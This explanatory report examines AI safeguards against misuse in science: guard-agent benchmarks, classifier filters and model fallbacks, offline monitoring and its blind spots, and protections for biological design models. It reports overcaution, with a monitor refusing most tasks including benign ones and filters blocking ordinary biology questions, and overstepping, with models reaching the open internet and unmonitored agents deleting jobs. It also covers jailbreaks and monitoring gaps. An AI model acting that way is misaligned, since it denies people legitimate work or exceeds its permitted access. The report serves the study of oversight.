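Adding a prompt monitor raised the average to 4.83, but SafeScientist then refused 90% of the tasks, and Zhu and colleagues counted each refusal as a 5. The two tasks it accepted must have averaged about 3.3, because (18 × 5 + 2 × 3.3) / 20 = 4.83. That is the same as the average without the monitor, so the extra gain came entirely from refusals. The quality scores for this version also come from only two papers.

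Refusal is a good response to a malicious request, but half of the benchmark's 240 tasks involve no bad intent. The full prompt monitor rejected 208 tasks (86.67%), so even if it rejected all 120 with a malicious user, it also rejected at least 88 of the other 120. A well-meaning researcher whose project has a hidden danger needs advice on how to do the work safely, but the benchmark scores such advice no higher than a refusal. SciSafetyBench also has no ordinary, low-risk tasks, so it cannot measure how often SafeScientist would obstruct everyday research.

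Zhu and colleagues found that the position of a guard matters. In physics, the average safety score of the ideas was 2.59 with no guard in the discussion. A guard in the opening discussion raised it only to 2.75, whereas a guard that worked with the agent writing the final summary raised it to 4.04. The pattern was similar in the other five fields. Objections raised in an early discussion may get lost before the final version.

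The ethics reviewer raised the papers' ethics scores by 44.4% on average. This figure probably overstates how much the reviewer helped. Zhu and colleagues gave the reviewer and the judge similar instructions, so the reviewer was revising each paper to meet criteria close to the ones the judge used to score it.

The results for instruments were less encouraging. When the user was honest, the AI used the instruments safely in 43.3% of scenarios without the monitor and 50.0% with it, a difference of eight scenarios out of 120 that could easily be chance. When someone gave the AI dangerous instructions, the monitor raised the rate of safe use from 5.8% to 47.5%. The monitor was therefore good at resisting dangerous instructions, but the AI still failed to use the instruments safely in half of the honest user's scenarios. The instruments were simulated in text, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge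 that the simulations may leave out details that matter in a real laboratory.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a Google system that proposes research hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it first screens the user's goal and rejects it if it seems unsafe. Because a harmless goal can lead to a dangerous idea, the system then reviews every hypothesis it generates and drops unsafe ones before the user sees them. Another agent monitors the overall direction of the research and alerts the user if that direction becomes worrying, which helps an honest scientist but would do little to stop a malicious one. The system logs everything it does, with its reasons, so that people can audit its decisions.

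Scientists also choose which ideas to pursue. In a study of existing drugs that might treat leukaemia, experts spent about three hours reviewing the proposals and selecting candidates to test on cells. No one could check each answer from a public chatbot nearly that thoroughly.

Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's goal screening on 1,200 dangerous goals covering 40 topics and slightly more than 2,000 safe ones. They report that it passed all the checks. If this means that it made no mistakes, its true rate of missed dangers is probably below 0.25% and its false alarm rate below 0.15%. Both rates would be much lower than those of the guards discussed earlier, such as HERALD, which wrongly flagged more than 1% of harmless prompts.

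The result may not hold for real users. Gottweis and colleagues created the goals with the help of language models, and such goals may be easier to sort than real ones. They have not published the dataset because it is sensitive, but they offer it on request. Their analysis, which they call preliminary, covers only the screening of goals. They say that developers should test every component of such a system separately, including the review of hypotheses.

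### Noticing hazards in the laboratory

Most of these tests judge what an AI writes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, argues that safety results for a chat model are not valid evidence about an agent that can browse the web, run code and operate tools. The difference is greatest in an automated laboratory, where a bad plan can cause a fire. Another survey, *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), says that safety there depends on how the software interacts with the hardware, materials, staff and procedures, not just on the language model.

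The LABSHIELD test by Sun and colleagues, in which models did much worse at planning safely than at multiple-choice questions, also helps explain why. In its more dangerous tasks, an agent should either stop and alert someone or refuse outright. GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in 32.9% of these tasks and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models on this measure, in 22.9%, compared with 5.5% for trained people. GPT-5.2 identified 70.4% of the hazards experts had listed, but only 41.8% of the hazards it named were on the experts' list. A laboratory using GPT-5.2 would get many doubtful warnings and still miss some real dangers.

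Part of the problem is visual, because the models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and tended to overlook transparent glassware, which is common in laboratories. They also missed more hazards in low-resolution images. Written safety rules helped, as they did with SciGuard. When Sun and colleagues removed them from the instructions of two models, the models' safety scores fell substantially.

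LABSHIELD also casts doubt on AI judges. GPT-4o gave GPT-5.2's plans 86.6 out of 100 and people's plans 88.4. Yet only 50.0% of GPT-5.2's plans agreed with experts' plans, compared with 85.4% of people's. Some of the plans that differed may still have been sound, but Sun and colleagues conclude that AI judges are too optimistic. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also judged SciGuard and SafeScientist, so those systems' safety scores may also be too high.

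*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an imperfect AI can make a laboratory safer if it overlooks different hazards than people do. Zhou and colleagues, who made an earlier test of laboratory safety, had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. The paper rejects this standard because people overlook hazards too.

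In LABSHIELD, people missed 15.2% of the listed hazards and GPT-5.2 missed 29.6%. If these misses were unrelated, the two together would miss about 4.5% (0.152 × 0.296). The benefit of using both would shrink if they tended to miss the same hazards or if people became less careful because they trusted the AI. The estimate does not apply to a laboratory that runs overnight with nobody there.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) argues that self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, need limits that hold even when the AI misjudges a danger, because unsupervised models often fail to identify hazards. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), software simulates each plan before the robot moves and compares it with fixed limits on things like container volume, stirring speed and which chemicals may be mixed. A language model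 might miss the error in an instruction to pour 300 millilitres into a 250-millilitre flask, but the instruction would fail the volume check.

These checks complement an AI guard because the two fail for different reasons. A fixed limit applies every time, but only to hazards that someone has anticipated. A laboratory's written safety rules also have to be translated into a form that software can check. *LabGuard* (2026) presents a system that does this automatically and then monitors a robot as it works. Its test includes 30 safe scenarios and 70 unsafe ones, so unlike SciSafetyBench, it can show whether a guard interrupts harmless work.

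AI may also help to find the missing rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a 2025 system by Chen and Cong that searches for unsafe ways of combining tools and runs each one to confirm that it is dangerous. The system then writes a rule against each one and tests whether the rule works.

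## How do AI companies filter dangerous science requests, and what does it cost researchers?

Public chatbots handle too many conversations for companies to investigate each request as thoroughly as a guard agent would, so companies rely mainly on safety classifiers, which are simpler and faster. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a very capable model, in June 2026 with a very strict classifier in front of it.

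### Building a classifier

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) outlines how the company built one of its classifiers. In general, the process goes like this:

1. Staff write a constitution, a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. One rule might allow questions about how vaccines work.
2. They turn the rules into training examples, each labelled as allowed or blocked. A language model can write these in large numbers.
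3. They train a small model on the examples. It has to be small because it must check every exchange without a noticeable delay.
4. The trained model gives each exchange a score, and staff choose a threshold above which the service will block or reroute it.
5. They test the classifier on new examples, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards.
6. They correct whatever caused the errors and repeat the process.

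Some errors come from the rules rather than the model, and fixing them means rewriting the rules. If the constitution treats all of toxicology as dangerous, even a perfectly trained classifier will block a parent's question about how much paracetamol is safe for a child.

Choosing a threshold means trading off false positives against false negatives. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful), and a service receives 10,000 requests about biology. Of these, 9,000 are everyday questions about health or homework, 980 come from researchers with legitimate projects, and 20 are harmful. The table gives invented results for three thresholds.

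| Threshold | Everyday questions flagged (of 9,000) | Researchers' questions flagged (of 980) | Harmful requests flagged (of 20) | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,000 | 960 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 300 | 878 | 19 | 1 |
| 70 | 40 | 400 | 14 | 6 |

Raising the filter's threshold from 10 to 40 lets through 6,700 more everyday questions and one more harmful request. Raising it again to 70 lets through 478 more questions from researchers, but also five more harmful requests. Researchers do worst at every threshold because their questions look most like the harmful ones.

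Developers often set the threshold for blocking requests lower than their tests alone would suggest, because real attackers will word requests in ways the tests did not include. This creates a safety margin of requests that developers block even though they are very probably harmless.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while retraining the classifier can reduce both. If the classifier learns from new examples that a patient's question about a blood test is harmless, the question's score might fall from 45 to 5, and it would pass even with the threshold at 10.

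### The launch of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When Anthropic launched them on June 9, anyone could use Fable 5, but only a small group of vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company widened the filter for Fable 5 to cover most requests about biology and chemistry. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice about the switch.

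Anthropic said it adopted the wider filter because it was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky biological research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone develop a gene therapy or design a dangerous virus.

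Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 sets out two risk thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

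The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from an exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to write a plan. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show that the model removes the advantage of specialist expertise, and specialists did slightly better when Anthropic ran a similar exercise with the next version.

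These concerns explain why the new filter affected scientists so much more than the old one. Few researchers ask how to make a weapon, so the old filter for weapons questions seldom affected them. The new filter withholds advanced help with biological research, which many of them want from the model.

At launch, the filter also caught many requests that were not advanced research. The Verge found that Fable 5 refused ordinary biology questions, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the AI blogger thezvi, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback, but that figure includes sessions on programming and office work. If 2% of sessions were about biology and 90% of those fell back, they would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate.

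Access to Fable 5 stopped for everyone on June 12 amid US export controls, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. A jailbreak had prompted the controls. The model was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked this jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure applies to a single cybersecurity technique, so it doesn't show how well the biology filter works.

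### The August update

Anthropic then rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. On August 7 it reported that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could now expect Fable 5 to answer far more everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means, and to help healthcare professionals more with clinical tasks.

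Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic's update to Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards narrowed the safety margin, so the classifier now allows some requests that it used to block as a precaution. Anthropic also says that retraining made the classifier better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones, so it can flag fewer harmless questions without missing more dual-use ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) calls the update a loosening, which accurately describes only the first change.

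The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks together, so it does not show who benefited. In the invented table, raising the threshold from 10 to 40 cuts total flags from 7,980 to 1,197, also an 85% drop. Everyday questions get 96% fewer flags, but researchers' questions get only 9% fewer. Since Anthropic kept virology and toxicology behind the filter, the real improvement was probably uneven in the same way.

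The figure is even less informative about false negatives, because so few of the total requests are harmful. At a threshold of 40, if the classifier in the table missed 10 of the 20 harmful requests instead of one, the overall reduction would be 85.1% instead of 85.0%. Anthropic published no miss rate with the update, but said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. A detailed list of misses could help an attacker, but a single overall rate would reveal little. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how much the update reduced safety, if at all.

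A miss rate would still need careful interpretation, because attackers can try again. Suppose a jailbreak works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but those attempts also give the company many chances to notice the account. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This works only if the classifiers are switched on, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a period when they did not run on contractor traffic.

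Anthropic's definition of "false positive" also leaves out some of the harmless requests from researchers that its filter blocks. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic does intend to block much of virology, so a vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus would not count as a false positive under this definition. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the areas with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no number. The company could report a rate close to zero even if its filter blocked most of the virologists who tried the model.

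The next two versions did little to help these researchers. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic again judged that the underlying model fell short of CB-2, and biology experts who had tested both versions rated the new one no more helpful for developing a weapon. Anthropic kept the safeguards because the model was still very capable in biology and the company was uncertain of its judgement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November version, shows that flagged biology queries still go to Opus 5.

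### What a fallback costs

How much a researcher loses depends on the task. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. A biologist with a similar troubleshooting question would lose little by getting an answer from Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5, provided Opus 5's own safeguards don't block the question.

The loss may be much larger in open-ended research. Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. The company also reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug design work around tenfold. Anthropic made these comparisons before it released Opus 5, so the gap between Fable and its current fallback may be smaller.

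A small gap between the two models is good for researchers but weakens the safeguard, because a fallback protects people only if the second model is clearly less dangerous. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, so it relies on Opus 5's own classifiers to prevent help with known weapons. The switch to Opus 5 mainly withholds the more advanced research help that might contribute to a new weapon.

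Falling back to newer Opus models would provide even less protection. In a protein design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. This may be why Anthropic still sends biology queries to the older Opus 5. If it keeps doing so as Fable improves, researchers without special access will fall further behind those who have it.

The filter checks files, search results and stored memory along with the user's message, so an uploaded paper can trigger a fallback even if the question about it is innocuous. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the same text may trigger the filter again. Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before any answer appears, but not for blocked cybersecurity requests. Innocent users also pay this charge, which is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks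 on the safeguards.

Fallbacks can also affect a study's results. Suppose a team uses Fable to summarise 1,000 papers, and the filter sends the 80 papers about pathogens to Opus. Any difference between those summaries and the rest might come from the change of model. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, advises researchers to record which model answered and when a fallback occurred. The apps label each answer with the model that wrote it. Software that connects directly to Fable receives a refusal by default, so its developer has to decide how to handle it.

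Confidentiality also concerns companies with unpublished drug candidates. At launch, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it store all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days. It uses the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives, and says it does not train models on them. By November it allowed some eligible customers to opt out, and it was developing a system to run safety checks on data held by the customer.

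### Was it right to launch with such a broad filter?

Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Compared with that delay, biologists lost very little, because they would have been using Opus 4.8 either way, and people in other fields got the stronger model sooner. Anthropic openly put coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch more quickly.

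There is also a more general argument for strictness when the possible harm is extreme. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is the better choice if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

that is, if *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If answering a harmful request is 100,000 times as costly as flagging a harmless one, the service should flag any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. A fallback also makes *C* smaller than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer. A company that reroutes requests can therefore justify a stricter filter than one that refuses them.

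Much depends on the size of *H*, which should include only the harm that Fable makes possible beyond what Opus 5 or a rival's model would. If a competitor's model offered equally good help without a filter, an attacker could use that model instead, and Anthropic's filter would inconvenience researchers while preventing little harm. Anthropic believes the extra harm is substantial, and says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

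The size of *C* is also uncertain, since the harm from slowing research is hard to see. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic gives these examples to explain why dual-use requests are difficult to sort. A strict filter would also obstruct valuable work like this, in the field where Anthropic sees AI's greatest opportunity to do good.

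The defence of the launch gets weaker with time. A crude filter is reasonable for a few weeks if the only alternative is a delay for everyone. But almost six months later, biologists who want Fable's full abilities still have to apply for vetting through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The relevant comparison now is with the more precise filter Anthropic might have built in that time.

### How OpenAI and Google differ

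OpenAI has used two classifiers in sequence. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a fast model that picks out exchanges about biology and a slower reasoning model that checks only those exchanges and determines whether the user can see the answer. A student's question about cell division would go to the second model as a biology question, and the second model would then allow the answer. Fable 5's launch filter, by contrast, rerouted most biology questions.

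OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, and SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that the company still combines separate biological filters with a model that refuses some questions itself.

Google's Co-Scientist rejects an unsafe goal instead of passing it to a weaker model. Because it also reviews the hypotheses, it can let a borderline project begin and remove a dangerous idea later. A chatbot company could similarly check answers as well as questions. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway through.

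The published figures do not show which company's filter is best. Google tested Co-Scientist's screening on prepared research goals, while Anthropic reported a change in how often its products switch models. A fair comparison would give all three companies' systems the same requests, including harmless ones from working biologists.

### Making release depend on the filter

Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the safeguards that filter cybersecurity and biology requests allow it to offer Fable to all users.

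Its chief executive has since made the condition stricter. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The company had rejected a similar option in June, when it chose to launch with a crude filter and refine it later.

Because the pause delays sales to the general public, Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to build better filters, but also a reason to decide too early that they are good enough. Amodei writes that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and on "how they test them". Outsiders could check Anthropic's decision more easily if the company published the filter's miss rate and the share of working biologists' requests that it blocks.

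A better filter would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated state group that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay is mainly to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment.

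## Can AI find misuse in the records of past use?

Offline monitoring is the review of stored exchanges. It happens too late to withhold an answer, but it can use slower and more capable models than a filter, which has to judge a request before the user gets an answer. It can also connect requests that someone made weeks apart or from different accounts, while a filter has little information beyond the current conversation.

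### From stored exchange to ban

The company first has to keep the exchanges, which some customers' contracts forbid. A language model then searches them for signs of misuse, often in stages, so that the most careful check covers only a small part of the total. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a review whose first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for a closer look. Anthropic was looking for misbehaviour by its own models, and it found four cybersecurity tests in which they had reached the open internet. A search for misuse by customers can work the same way.

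Each stage can discard real cases along with false alarms. Anthropic also monitors how its staff use AI. The second stage of that system cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). People then read about 50 of the remaining records a week.

Checking only a sample of exchanges saves more work. If a company checks each exchange with probability *q*, its chance of checking at least one of *n* suspicious exchanges is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Anthropic samples some of its internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%, which gives an 86% chance for 1,000 suspicious exchanges but only a 2% chance for ten. A sample can therefore reveal a long campaign but will usually miss a short one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a security blog, points out that the hacking incidents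 that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Investigators next need to know which flagged exchanges belong together. In 2025 Anthropic described two techniques for this. Clio groups similar conversations. Hierarchical summarisation summarises each exchange and then summarises those summaries, so an investigator can start with a short overview of an account instead of thousands of messages. Login records may also show that several accounts have the same operator, or that many people share one account.

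People then decide whether to clear the user, ban the account or tell the authorities. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for violations of every kind. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. The error rate across all bans could be much lower, because operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, though some innocent people probably don't appeal either.

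### What a series of requests can show

In one of Anthropic's cases, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The user asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each request looked mundane, although the work as a whole was an attempt to get around European trade controls. Records can also reveal that a thief is using a customer's account. Anthropic caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests.

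A series of questions can be much more informative than a single one. Suppose one user in 100,000 wants to build a weapon, and such a user is three times as likely as an honest scientist to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the probability of bad intent to about 3 in 100,000, which is far too low to justify any action. Ten such questions, if each were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise the probability to about 37%.

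In practice, the questions are rarely independent evidence of misuse. An honest virologist who asks one of them will probably ask the other nine, because they all belong to the same project, so all ten are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Clues unrelated to the subject matter, such as a false statement about the user's employer, are better evidence.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic pays people, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. In August 2026 the company disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledges that many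 vendors did not screen them strictly enough. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging of flags, so there was no list of suspicious exchanges to review.

Anthropic still had the conversations and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who worked on the same system, had produced 757, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately ask for harmful content to test a model. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62.

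Without AI, this review would have been impossible. With it, people had only about 1,200 transcripts to sort and 62 to explain.

How reassuring the result is depends on how much misuse Sonnet 5 would have caught. If two contractors had misused the models, a review with a 90% chance of catching each, independently, would have missed both only 1% of the time. With a 50% chance, it would have missed both 25% of the time. The red-teaming transcripts could help establish the real figure, because the people who wrote them know which ones asked for something dangerous. The review also covered only the contractors' side of each conversation, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a harmful answer.

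Another reason Anthropic gives for thinking the gap did little harm is that anyone seeking serious help with a biological weapon would need repeated exchanges over weeks, not just a handful. thezvi agrees that sustained use is riskier but thinks one exchange could make a large difference to someone stuck on a single problem.

Even a perfect review would have come too late to prevent harm. Anthropic had built classifiers for this kind of content, but they did not run on this traffic for eleven months. The company revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and its main worry is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. thezvi considers this the right worry, given how long such mistakes last and how many exchanges they affect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a smaller incident of the same kind, in which AI agents worked unmonitored on a sensitive computing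 cluster. Staff noticed them only after one had deleted many jobs.

Simple checks might find such gaps sooner. An operator could regularly send a test request through every route to the model that should trigger the filter, and raise an alarm if no flag appears. It could also treat millions of exchanges with no recorded flags as a warning, since a broken filter is more likely than perfect behaviour. Logging should have its own switch, so that flags are still recorded when blocking is turned off.

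### The September 2026 disclosure

The contractor review found no misuse, but Anthropic's investigators found worrying activity among its customers. The five biological cases that Bettelheim and Owens reported come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). All five involved working scientists who had got around the company's ban on use from certain regions.

In May 2026, the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus, along with every related exchange. Investigators looked further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. They found that the request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models, a network that blocking the request had not revealed.

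Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning risky work on a different virus. Filters on the stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical. Even so, the case shows how much help a user can get before offline monitoring leads to a ban.

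A third account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and its login records linked it to accounts that Anthropic had already banned. One customer had used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Producing work of this quality in an hour is in tension with Anthropic's argument that serious help takes weeks, although a grant application is far from being a weapon.

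The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms, mostly with medical aims. The filter let most of this work through by design, because it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the team was studying. That could be a sign of concealment, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished work confidential.

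Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. It also told the authorities and other AI companies about the covert platform. The platform's operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partner services with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store what users write.

We do not know whether any of these scientists meant harm. Anthropic does not claim that they did, and it banned the accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so it did not have to judge their intent. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, discussed the military institute with Volz for the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," he said. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official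 who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, told Volz that it contained examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, a much stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the company withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, partly to protect people who may be innocent.

The cases are also a poor guide to how common such activity is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. In a broader search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

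To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Much of what the public can learn about the problem therefore depends on what one company decides to investigate and disclose. In ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says it is uncomfortable for AI companies to make such value judgements without democratic oversight.

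### Confidential research

In the search that found 35 research efforts, Anthropic also examined the work of many scientists who had done nothing dangerous. A drug company may not want outsiders to see a molecule before it files a patent, and strict rules govern who may read reports on a drug's safety. Storing records creates further risks, because thieves can steal them and governments can request them. Anthropic processes law enforcement requests, which can cover the content of conversations.

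Many organisations in regulated industries therefore chose zero data retention. The provider then analyses prompts and responses and discards them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A filter can still work, but offline monitoring has no records to review. The 30-day storage rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026 mainly affected these organisations, because Anthropic already kept the conversations of ordinary subscribers.

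Even 30 days is short for some purposes. If Anthropic had deleted the contractors' conversations after a month, it would have had about 12 million exchanges to review at any one time instead of 133 million. Research projects last months or years, so a 30-day record may contain only part of one.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read anything. Monitoring remains compulsory, as The Stack notes, but each customer can choose among the privacy options.

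OpenAI has tested a similar system called Private Safety Processing. The software looks for patterns of misuse across related exchanges and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal, but not the text itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

| | Who holds the records | Who receives an alert from later review |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention alone | Nobody | Nobody |
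| Anthropic's 30-day storage | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's keys | OpenAI, without the text |

Anthropic's approach suits a large bank or drug company that wants to catch a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen password. Such a company has a security team, and its staff may recognise a legitimate project that would puzzle an outsider. The approach is much weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer receives the alert. OpenAI's signal avoids this problem, but OpenAI's staff may struggle to tell a false alarm from a real one without the text.

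Dividing the records among customers could also make it harder to connect accounts, as Anthropic did to uncover the reseller. Anthropic's software might still compare patterns across customers, but an investigator who can read only one customer's alerts cannot.

Anthropic announced its system in September and planned to make it widely available later in the autumn. Until then, the company let eligible customers opt out of storage and accepted a temporary gap in its monitoring of very capable models, although the filters still ran.

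How well customers handle the alerts will depend on who receives them. A university could send them to a biosafety officer from outside the laboratory in question, but a start-up with two employees has nobody independent to send them to.

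## How can biological design models be guarded when they cannot refuse?

A chatbot's safeguards depend partly on what the user writes, but many biological design models take no written requests. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists record as a string of letters. A user might give a protein model part of such a string and have it fill in the rest. A vaccine developer and someone planning harm could submit the same letters. Chan and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests requires the model to represent what the user intends, which models of sequences and structures cannot do.

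Some newer tools, such as Pinal, let users describe the protein they want in plain English, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. Developers could filter these descriptions before they reach the model. But refusals are an unreliable sign of safety. Chan and colleagues cite a test, SPIKE-Bench, in which language models' refusals poorly predicted the risk scores of the protein sequences they generated.

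Biological design models cannot refuse harmful requests, so they need other safeguards. Developers can leave hazardous data out of training, screen the model's designs, or mark the designs so that investigators can trace them. Companies that make DNA can check a design before producing it. Developers can also limit who uses a model. Google DeepMind allows only selected researchers to use its protein designer AlphaProteo, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

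### How many models have a safeguard?

Very few biological AI models have documented safeguards. The latest count, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguard, and more than half of those are leading general language models. Excluding leading general language models, the share is 1.4%. An earlier survey of 375 biological tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that 3% had safeguards.

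Going by Epoch AI's percentages, about 17 specialised models have safeguards. Eleven had safety techniques applied after the main training, six were trained on filtered data, and only one had filters on requests or outputs during use. Filtering during use may be rare partly because universities build most biological models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say developers lack ready access to the resources needed to run a monitored service.

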